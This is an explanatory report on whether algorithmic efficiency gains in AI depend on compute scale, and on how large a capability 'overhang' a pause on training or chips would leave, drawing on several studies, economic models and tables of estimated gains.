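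### Gains that stay constant and gains that grow

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which compute would have to increase to give the same benefit without it. Most estimates treat this gain as a single number. A more general definition makes it a function of compute, *f*(*C*), such that a model trained with the new method on *C* ÷ *f*(*C*) operations performs as well as one trained with the old method on *C* operations.

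If *f* is 3 at every scale, the new method saves two-thirds of the compute. If the improvement depends on scale, *f* grows as *C* grows. The table shows an invented example of each.

| Compute used with the old method | Constant gain | Growing gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3 times | 1 time (no benefit) |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 3 times | 10 times |
| 10²² FLOP | 3 times | 100 times |

A researcher limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP would adopt the first method and probably discard the second, even though it is far better in large runs. A compute freeze could therefore stop people from discovering such methods as well as using them.

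### Replacing the parts of a modern model

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models from 2012 to 2023. They started with a very small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, built from current standard parts. They replaced one part at a time with an alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (its error in predicting text).

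| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals inside the network before each step instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| Adjusting parameters with the AdamW algorithm instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67 times |
| Encoding the positions of words with rotations instead of fixed waves | 1.44 times |
| Using the activation function SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Changing how the size of the adjustments varies during training | Less than 1.05 times |

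They also compared the complete modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one word at a time and was a leading design before the transformer. Based on the product of the separate gains, including the gain from switching to an early transformer, the modern model should need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but it needed 7.9 times less.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing a model to a car. A Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so swapping only the engine makes the modern engine look more valuable than it was. The size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. For four of the transformer's newer parts, multiplying their individual gains gives a combined gain of 3.55 times. The measured gain is 1.33 times when Gundlach and colleagues compare lines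 fitted to many models, but 2.7 times when they compare individual training runs.

All of these gains come from tiny runs, in which a modern transformer needs only about 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach the loss used for the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues multiply the measured factor of 7.9 by rough estimates from other research for three improvements they didn't test: 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each word), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The result is 76, about 290 times smaller than the 22,000 figure. Either that figure is much too high or the same improvements are worth far more in large runs.

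### LSTMs and transformers at increasing sizes

To find out, they trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers with older parts at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. They estimated that no model could get its loss below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable, and subtracted that amount from each model's loss. The remaining loss fell as a power of compute, with a different exponent for each design.

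| Design | Remaining loss is proportional to | Reduction from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | *C*^(−0.067) | 14.3% |
| Retro transformer | *C*^(−0.089) | 18.5% |
| Modern transformer | *C*^(−0.093) | 19.3% |

The two transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the newer parts bring a roughly constant gain. The LSTM improves more slowly, which means that the transformer's advantage must grow. Setting the two losses equal gives the shape of the gain function:

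- LSTM with compute *C*: loss = *a* × *C*^(−0.067)
- Transformer with compute *C* ÷ *f*: loss = *b* × (*C* ÷ *f*)^(−0.093)
- Therefore *f*(*C*) is proportional to *C*^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093), or about *C*^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute thus multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9. In and around the experimental range, the advantage grew from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. This is the most direct evidence that an important gain depended on scale.

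The other scale-dependent change was in how developers split compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on size. With 100 times the compute, their formula calls for a model about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion, or about tenfold each. This became known as Chinchilla scaling, after their model. The older advice wasted little compute in small runs but more in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the gain from switching and trained no models to test it. They also assumed that developers had followed each recipe, which is unknown for many models.

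They then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The last column uses logarithms to divide the credit.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| **Total** | **About 3,360 times** | **100%** |

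The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies for a decade.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The estimate for 2023 extends the curves by roughly five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 times falls inside that range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any proposed figure, so the agreement is weak confirmation. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain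 in every version of the calculation, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total.

The slope for LSTMs may also be wrong. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers efficiently but have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs could narrow their gap with transformers or change how fast it grows. Similarly, people long thought that SGD was much worse than newer algorithms for training transformers, until careful tuning removed most of the difference.

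The totals have also changed between versions of the paper. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of that smaller gain came from the switch to transformers, which was a one-time change.

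The true dependence on scale could be stronger. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2 times, but Forethought cites two studies in which it grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, with one putting the gain at 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20 times at only 10²⁰. Some other improvements become less useful as compute grows. Another paper that Forethought cites finds this for filtering out poor training data, which helps small runs, but with enough compute the best policy is not to filter at all.

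The experiments cover only pre-training, so they leave out reasoning models, which is a bigger omission. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on reasoning probably depends on scale, because a small model rarely solves a problem and training then has few successes to reinforce. Nobody has measured *f*(*C*) for this kind of training, which produced much of the recent progress.

Scale dependence also complicates the yearly rates of efficiency improvement estimated from published models. Suppose developers discover nothing new but train a mixture-of-experts transformer on more compute each year. Its efficiency would appear to rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because *f* grows with compute, but it wouldn't rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer if the mixture-of-experts design gives a constant twofold gain. An analyst using the LSTM as the baseline would report steady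 algorithmic progress and might expect it to continue during a compute freeze, even though all of it came from larger training runs.

### A test on scaled-down versions of GPT-2

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, that the largest gains depend on compute. They trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They calculated the gain from each change by dividing the number of steps the standard model needed by the number the modified model needed to match it. A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

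| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three combined | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues classify the first two changes as dependent on compute and the others as independent of it. Attention is the part of a transformer that relates words in a text to one another. Multi-query attention reduces the memory this takes, and sparse attention skips some of the comparisons between words. Both worsened the smaller model's performance and had little effect on the larger model's.

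The results fit the classification only loosely. Neither of the supposedly compute-dependent changes helped at either size, so the claim that they help at larger sizes rests on other research. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline were real and continued, those changes would soon provide very little benefit as models grew.

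Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped after about a twelfth of the steps a full-size version would need. One result also contradicts the definition of the gain. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the standard model, 3.418 against 3.542. It must have matched the standard model's final loss before the end of training, which should give a gain above 1 rather than 0.96. The same problem affects multi-query attention, though the difference in loss is tiny.

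Sanderson and colleagues base their claim about the largest gains mostly on their reading of older papers. For the transformer, they compare the training compute of translation models from 2017. The base transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the best earlier model for English to French had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about 23 times as much. A second comparison gives a ratio of about 50. These comparisons support a large gain at one scale but can't show how the gain changes with scale.

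Henry Josephson, a member of the team, described the work in a guest article for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, but he gives no calculation, and the small experiments can't support such a precise figure. The experiments do show that some methods help even tiny models, so a compute freeze would not stop algorithmic progress altogether.

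### Progress at a fixed small target

If small runs benefit little from better methods, the compute needed to match a particular small model should fall slowly. One record suggests that it has fallen fast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5 times a year:

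- 700^(1/7) = about 2.5

Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach and colleagues' findings as efficiency gains of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. Over seven years, 1.5 times a year would give only a 17-fold gain. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which contributes most to Gundlach and colleagues' total, can't explain the gains in the GPT-2 record.

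But the factor of 700 may include better hardware. Cunningham and colleagues attribute all of it to algorithms, but they give no source for the figure and don't say that the hardware stayed the same. Training time also falls when developers use faster chips or more of them. If hardware improved by 1.5 times a year, the long-run rate for compute per dollar, it would account for a factor of 17. That would leave a factor of about 41 for algorithms, or 1.7 times a year, which is only a little above the small-scale rate.

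Even a factor of 41 would be hard to explain from the experiments on small models. Multiplying the measured 1.33 from newer transformer parts by the rough estimates for mixture-of-experts models and better data gives about 8. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-2 is far larger than the models Gundlach and colleagues trained, and they counted no improvements after 2023. The GPT-2 record is a good reason to doubt that small-scale progress has been very slow, but it doesn't show that small-scale progress has kept pace with the frontier.

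The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a cleaner comparison. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain, or about 6.5-fold per year. Faster chips can't explain the gain because the hardware is fixed.

The contest measures time rather than operations, though, so contestants also gain by using the chips more fully. In Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, for example, FlashAttention cut training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of steps needed. These savings end once the chips are fully used. Contestants also started from a program that left plenty of room for improvement and tuned everything for a single target, so a developer couldn't expect a 6.5-fold gain each year across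 all its work.

### Would researchers adapt to scarce compute?

The speedrun shows what can happen when people have a reason to improve small runs, but most leading developers have had little reason to do so. As an alternative explanation for the scale-dependent gains, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected ever more compute and were looking for ways to use it. If compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers would turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the scarcity of an input affects which inventions people look for.

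The disagreement is easier to see in a deliberately extreme model from the same paper. Let *T* be training compute and *A* the quality of the algorithms:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further doesn't increase capability until *T* also grows. If capability works this way, a compute freeze eventually stops progress however good the research is. Cunningham and colleagues object that *A* measures only the kind of algorithm people have chosen to develop, and that under a lasting freeze people might develop another kind that the formula doesn't cover.

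The cost of improving small runs seems low enough for this to happen. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, doubling the speed would take about 70 improvements and cost about $175,000, which is trivial for a leading AI company. The cost of each improvement would probably rise as contestants ran out of easy ones. AI agents have already run into this problem. They found some savings cheaply, but in METR's test their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

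Small experiments also sometimes produce methods that work at much larger scales. Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters, was an early success in the speedrun, and the developers of the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later adopted it. This weakens the idea that researchers need enormous runs to find anything important, but it doesn't show how many good methods fail in small tests and are never tried again.

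DeepSeek's response to the export controls is the closest example of a leading developer adapting to scarce chips. Its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips, and performed about as well or slightly worse. But Josephson points out that the most important methods behind V3 work best at scale. DeepSeek had less compute than its American rivals, but still enough to test and use such methods.

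Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at Forethought, argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress didn't slow when the largest training runs became so expensive that fewer of them took place. Josephson replies that "small" experiments have grown. Leading companies now run them on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago and may be enough to reveal a scale-dependent gain. Both can be right, since researchers may not need the largest runs to find better methods but do need experiments large enough for the benefit to show. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so a limit on those runs alone could leave most of its experiments unaffected.

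## Models of a pause and the size of the overhang it leaves

A shortage of compute can slow AI progress because developers train smaller models and run fewer of the experiments that lead to better methods. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) combined both effects in a small economic model. They built it to study slower growth in compute spending, but its equations can also describe a pause.

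### Why progress follows compute in the model

The model has two equations:

- *Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)
- the yearly change in *A* is proportional to *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*Y* is the 50% time horizon, *C* is training compute, *E* is experiment compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. *F* can be any smooth function.

The second equation is standard in the economics of research. λ describes how much it helps to run more experiments at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many experiments bring twice as much improvement. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage gain from a given amount of experimenting.

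Algorithms therefore improve at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing. When it does, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that of *E*. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, so going from fourfold to twofold growth a year halves the rate.) If developers also split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, the time horizon grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute.

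Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the time horizon rises with effective compute to the power of 0.454. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. The time horizon would then triple each year and double in a little over seven months, as it did in METR's record from 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubled each year, algorithmic efficiency would grow 1.7-fold and the time horizon would take nearly 15 months to double.

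This version leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add them, using estimates for OpenAI, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. With the same estimates, if compute stopped growing but OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, long-run growth would be only about a seventh of normal.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods are nearly the same and only the compute differs. The model implies that time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic axes should rise in a straight line, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of data. The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its larger Llama models on no more text than the smaller ones. After adjusting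 for that, a single slope explained 95%.

They don't consider this decisive. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR usually does. The test also covers only the first equation. It compares models that use the same methods, so it can't show how much experiment compute it takes to find better methods, which matters more for a pause.

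### The forecast delays

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

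The delays are also longer if each extra unit of compute helps less than the last, and the flattening line is some evidence that it does. In that case, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

Progress has already been faster than the trend behind these dates. At a doubling time of seven months, going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025 to a 40-hour working week would have taken until spring 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours in 2026, though on a different set of tasks.

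This affects more than the dates, because the derivation assumes that compute and time horizons both grow at constant rates, and METR's latest doubling time for recent models is about half of the old seven months. If time horizons strictly followed compute, the growth rate of compute should have roughly doubled too. METR is confident that, at Anthropic at least, faster growth in training compute did not cause the latest speed-up. The model may describe average growth over several years well, but it does not account for a new method such as training models to reason.

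### What happens after compute stops growing

Whitfill and colleagues did not apply their model to a pause. The calculations below extend their equations to that case, using round numbers.

Rearranging the second equation shows that *A*^β rises each year by an amount proportional to *E*^λ, so algorithmic efficiency depends on a running total of all past experiments. If λ is 1 and experiment compute grows fourfold a year, the past year accounts for three-quarters of that total.

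A pause leaves a gap in the total. If developers afterwards get all the compute they would have had without the pause, the gap stays the same size while the total grows rapidly around it. As a share of the total, the gap halves every

half-life = ln 2 ÷ (λ × *g*)

where *g* is the growth rate of experiment compute. For fourfold growth, *g* is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the half-life is half a year when λ is 1. (Whitfill and colleagues also say that their model settles within months at recent growth rates.)

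Suppose experiment compute is frozen for two years, during which efficiency would otherwise have tripled each year. Efficiency instead doubles in the first year and rises 1.4-fold in the second, because the problems get harder while experiment compute stays the same. The total gain is 2.9-fold instead of ninefold. Compute then jumps to the level it would have reached without the freeze.

| Time since the pause ended | Efficiency, compared with no pause |
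|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| 6 months | 68% |
| 1 year | 85% |
| 2 years | 96% |

If compute instead resumes its old growth rate from the level at which it stopped, it stays two years behind for good, and algorithms end up two years behind as well. The research done during the pause gives developers only a temporary lead over where they would be if they had lost those two years entirely. That lead is worth about 0.4 years of normal progress at the restart, 0.2 years after one year and almost nothing after two, because new experiments soon dwarf those done during the pause.

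The same equations lead to either full catch-up or a permanent delay, the two simplified outcomes from the start of the debate, depending on whether compute returns to its old path.

The half-life is probably too short. If running twice as many experiments at once brings only 1.4 times as much improvement, λ is 0.5 and the half-life doubles to a year. Sandberg argues that researchers often need one result before they can plan the next experiment, which is a reason to expect a low λ. The simple version also doesn't account for researchers leaving. Even if all research stopped for two years, the model would put efficiency back at 81% of its no-pause level one year after developers got their chips. So fast a recovery is hard to believe if many researchers had left the field.

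### A two-year pause in numbers

The table gives the size of the overhang on the day a two-year pause ends, assuming that compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. A gain in usable effective compute then converts to time as follows:

years of normal progress = ln(gain) ÷ ln 12

The last column uses a regression by Cunningham and colleagues, in which ECI rises by about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in compute, or 15 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, twelvefold annual growth in effective compute would add 16 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI has observed.

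| What happens during the pause | Gain | Years of normal progress | ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only large training runs stop | 144 times | 2.0 | 32 |
| Training and experiments stop, but chips accumulate | 16 times | 1.1 | 18 |
| Compute is frozen, algorithms improve 3 times a year | 9 times | 0.9 | 14 |
| Compute is frozen, algorithms slow down as in the model | 2.9 times | 0.4 | 7 |
| Compute is frozen, algorithms improve 1.1 times a year | 1.2 times | Under 0.1 | 1 |
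| Research stops, spending is flat, chips give 1.5 times more per dollar each year | 2.25 times | 0.3 | 5 |
| Everything is frozen | None | 0 | 0 |

The 144-fold gain is an upper limit because it assumes that researchers keep improving algorithms at the normal rate without doing any large runs. That is doubtful if many of the best methods show their value only at scale. The three rows with frozen compute cover the range of opinion on this question, from almost no overhang if efficiency gains need growing compute to nearly a year's progress if they don't.

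An overhang of 32 ECI points would be obvious because it is almost twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. A jump of five or seven points could be indistinguishable from the normal scatter of new models around the trend.

The delay that remains once developers have used up the overhang is the length of the pause minus the overhang. It ranges from nothing in the first row to the full two years in the last, so a pause that leaves a smaller overhang delays AI for longer.

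The table assumes that compute growth depends only on whether the policy allows it. But a pause would probably slow chip purchases even without a rule against them, because revenue would grow more slowly. However, Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips beforehand, which would make the overhang larger than these growth rates imply.

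### What limits the release

If a pause capped only large training runs, developers could start them as soon as the cap was lifted, because the chips would already be in data centres. After a freeze on chips, developers would first have to buy or build what they had missed. Epoch AI has estimated how long that takes at different scales.

| What a developer needs to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
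| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI thought OpenAI probably had over $15 billion of compute in 2025. Sixteen times as much would cost about $240 billion at constant prices, close to the scale at which the industry would need new factories. So compute could not quickly return to its old path after a two-year freeze on chips, and the permanent delay seems to describe that kind of pause better.

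xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when similar projects usually took one to two years. A government that wanted to catch up could also pay for many projects at once. But local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the equations leave out the time developers need to train models once the chips are in place. Developers would also have good reason not to use the whole overhang in one run. Epoch AI notes that it helps to test a method with somewhat more compute before using far more. A series of increasingly large runs, each lasting weeks or months, would spread the jump over much of a year. People outside the companies would then see some intermediate models, though not for long.

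AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that one way to enforce a temporary pause is to make companies spend all their compute on inference, which means running existing models. Chip makers would keep their customers, so the stock of chips might go on growing at close to its normal pace. But the rule would also take away the compute for experiments, so it corresponds to the second row of the table, where the overhang is 1.1 years instead of two.

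When the rule ended, companies could switch chips from inference to training, but only by serving fewer customers. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a small cluster can run the finished model. Data centres built only for inference could therefore be smaller and more scattered than those built for training. That would make their chips harder to use for training, although methods of training across several sites might reduce this problem.

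A shortage of skilled people is the other possible limit. Heninger's historical search suggests that experienced staff leave a banned field and students avoid it. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* guessed that a pause would have this effect only if it lasted at least five years and people worldwide expected it to continue. That is plausible for a cap on the largest runs, since companies would still need engineers to improve and sell their existing models. It is less plausible for a ban on research, because researchers would have to find other work almost immediately.

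A pause could also change who exploits the overhang. AI Impacts warns that the leading companies may lose their lead, because rivals can catch up while the leaders' models aren't improving. When the pause ended, more companies would be able to do the largest training runs, and each would have a reason to go first.

### AI-assisted research during a pause

A pause in training stops AI research assistants from improving, but developers can still run more copies of them if chips keep accumulating. These copies could in principle make up for some of the progress lost to the pause.

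AI research assistants are already useful. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the average OpenAI researcher was running experiments at the highest rate since the company began tracking this in January 2025. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and researchers rarely handed over high-level planning. Assistants that mainly help people run more experiments would quickly run short of work if experiment compute were frozen.

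The most important question for a long pause is whether AI assistance could keep progress accelerating without any more compute or people. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three numbers:

return to research × extra research per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency growth > 1

They put the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The last number is 6.5, from the regression. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if one more ECI point makes research more than about 15% more productive. At that threshold, each extra point would improve algorithms enough to add another point.

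Their estimate of the actual figure is about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Each extra point would then lead to a little under 0.6 of another, which would lead to about a third of a point. These further gains would keep shrinking and add up to between one and one and a half points.

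This result is fragile because both the gain and the threshold are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker still. But they also think the benefit per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 understates its current value. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. Using that rate instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The threshold rises again if research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year. This is a real possibility, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

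Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it, because AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI finds a way to run one of them with a tenth of the compute. Total compute falls by 45%. Eliminating that process entirely would save only another 5% of the original total, because the other process has not changed. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary speedup a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, for example in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. METR found that agents' progress on the speedrun nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, which is an early sign of the same limit.

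The size of the overhang therefore depends partly on when the pause begins. If AI assistants still needed frequent help at that point, their work would probably add little to it. If the pause began after models could do most AI research themselves, those models might keep improving algorithms for as long as they had chips to run on. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective.

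### Whether an overhang is a reason not to pause

The best-known argument for avoiding an overhang is in Sam Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023. It argued that a gradual transition to human-level AI would be better than a sudden one, because people and institutions would have time to adapt. It described an early start to that transition, followed by slow progress, as the safest possibility, partly because less of a compute overhang would have built up by the time the transition began.

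The same statement said that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute and to slow down at critical moments, so its argument was not against all slowing down. Altman has since moved further in that direction. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, he said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

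Starting early avoids a stock of unused chips by using them sooner, but this also brings dangerous capabilities closer. The argument for starting early therefore holds only if slower progress later is worth more than the years given up at the beginning.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a fuller case against pausing in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She expects a realistic pause to leave out hardware, because graphics chips have many other uses. If their performance per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, it will rise 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If the pause were lifted all at once, developers could immediately use the better chips for training, and capabilities could jump too fast for anyone to find and correct dangerous behaviour. She also argues that safety researchers would learn little during the pause, since they would have only old models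 to study.

Belrose's hardware figures imply a 16-fold gain over a ten-year pause, which is worth only about 1.1 years of normal progress at twelvefold growth a year. The pause would thus end in a jump of about 18 ECI points, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and leave AI almost nine years behind where it would have been. Larger budgets and better algorithms could make the jump much bigger, but those depend on what the pause allows. The hardware figures alone support Belrose's claim that there would be a jump, but not the idea that it would cancel most of the delay.

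*Against “argument from overhang risk”* gives the main reply, which is that faster progress after a pause makes the pause harmful only if it removes more useful time than the pause added. If the pause ends before anyone would have built dangerous AI, catching up fully removes the whole delay. But if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause gains time however fast the rebound is.

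Suppose that AI would become dangerous in 18 months without a pause. Instead, governments stop large training runs for two years, and developers then return to the old path within six months. AI becomes dangerous after about 2.3 years, so the pause gains roughly ten months. But developers pass through all the intermediate levels of capability in less than four months instead of 18. People who think safety research needs the most advanced models could reasonably call this a bad trade, while those who think the extra ten months could produce better laws or theory could reasonably accept it.

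The comparison changes if developers take longer to use up the overhang. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that many people who worry about overhangs already expect only a year or two between very useful AI and dangerous AI. A rebound would take away much of that time only if it happened within months, or at most about a year. A rebound that fast is quite possible if developers already have the chips, but it would almost certainly take longer if they first had to rebuild their stock.

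In an AI Impacts essay on the cruxes of this debate, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that an overhang does no harm while a limit holds, so much depends on how the limit ends. It could expire on a fixed date, a court could strike it down, or a government could drop it in a hurry after a rival country made a surprising advance. Stein-Perlman recommends planning the end in advance, for example with a ceiling on training compute that rises gradually.

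Ending a pause gradually would make a large difference. If developers had a full two-year overhang and the ceiling returned them to the old path over the next two years, capability would grow at twice its normal speed during that period. Over four years, the same catch-up would require only one and a half times the normal speed. Belrose objects that even a phased return means faster progress than there would have been without a pause, and that politicians are unlikely to keep to a careful schedule. The first point is true, but doubling the pace is far less abrupt than making two years' progress in one training run.

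The ceiling would also have to account for better algorithms, which make a training run of any permitted size more effective. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. These restrictions would also reduce the overhang, but they would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because research doesn't require a large building that inspectors could find.
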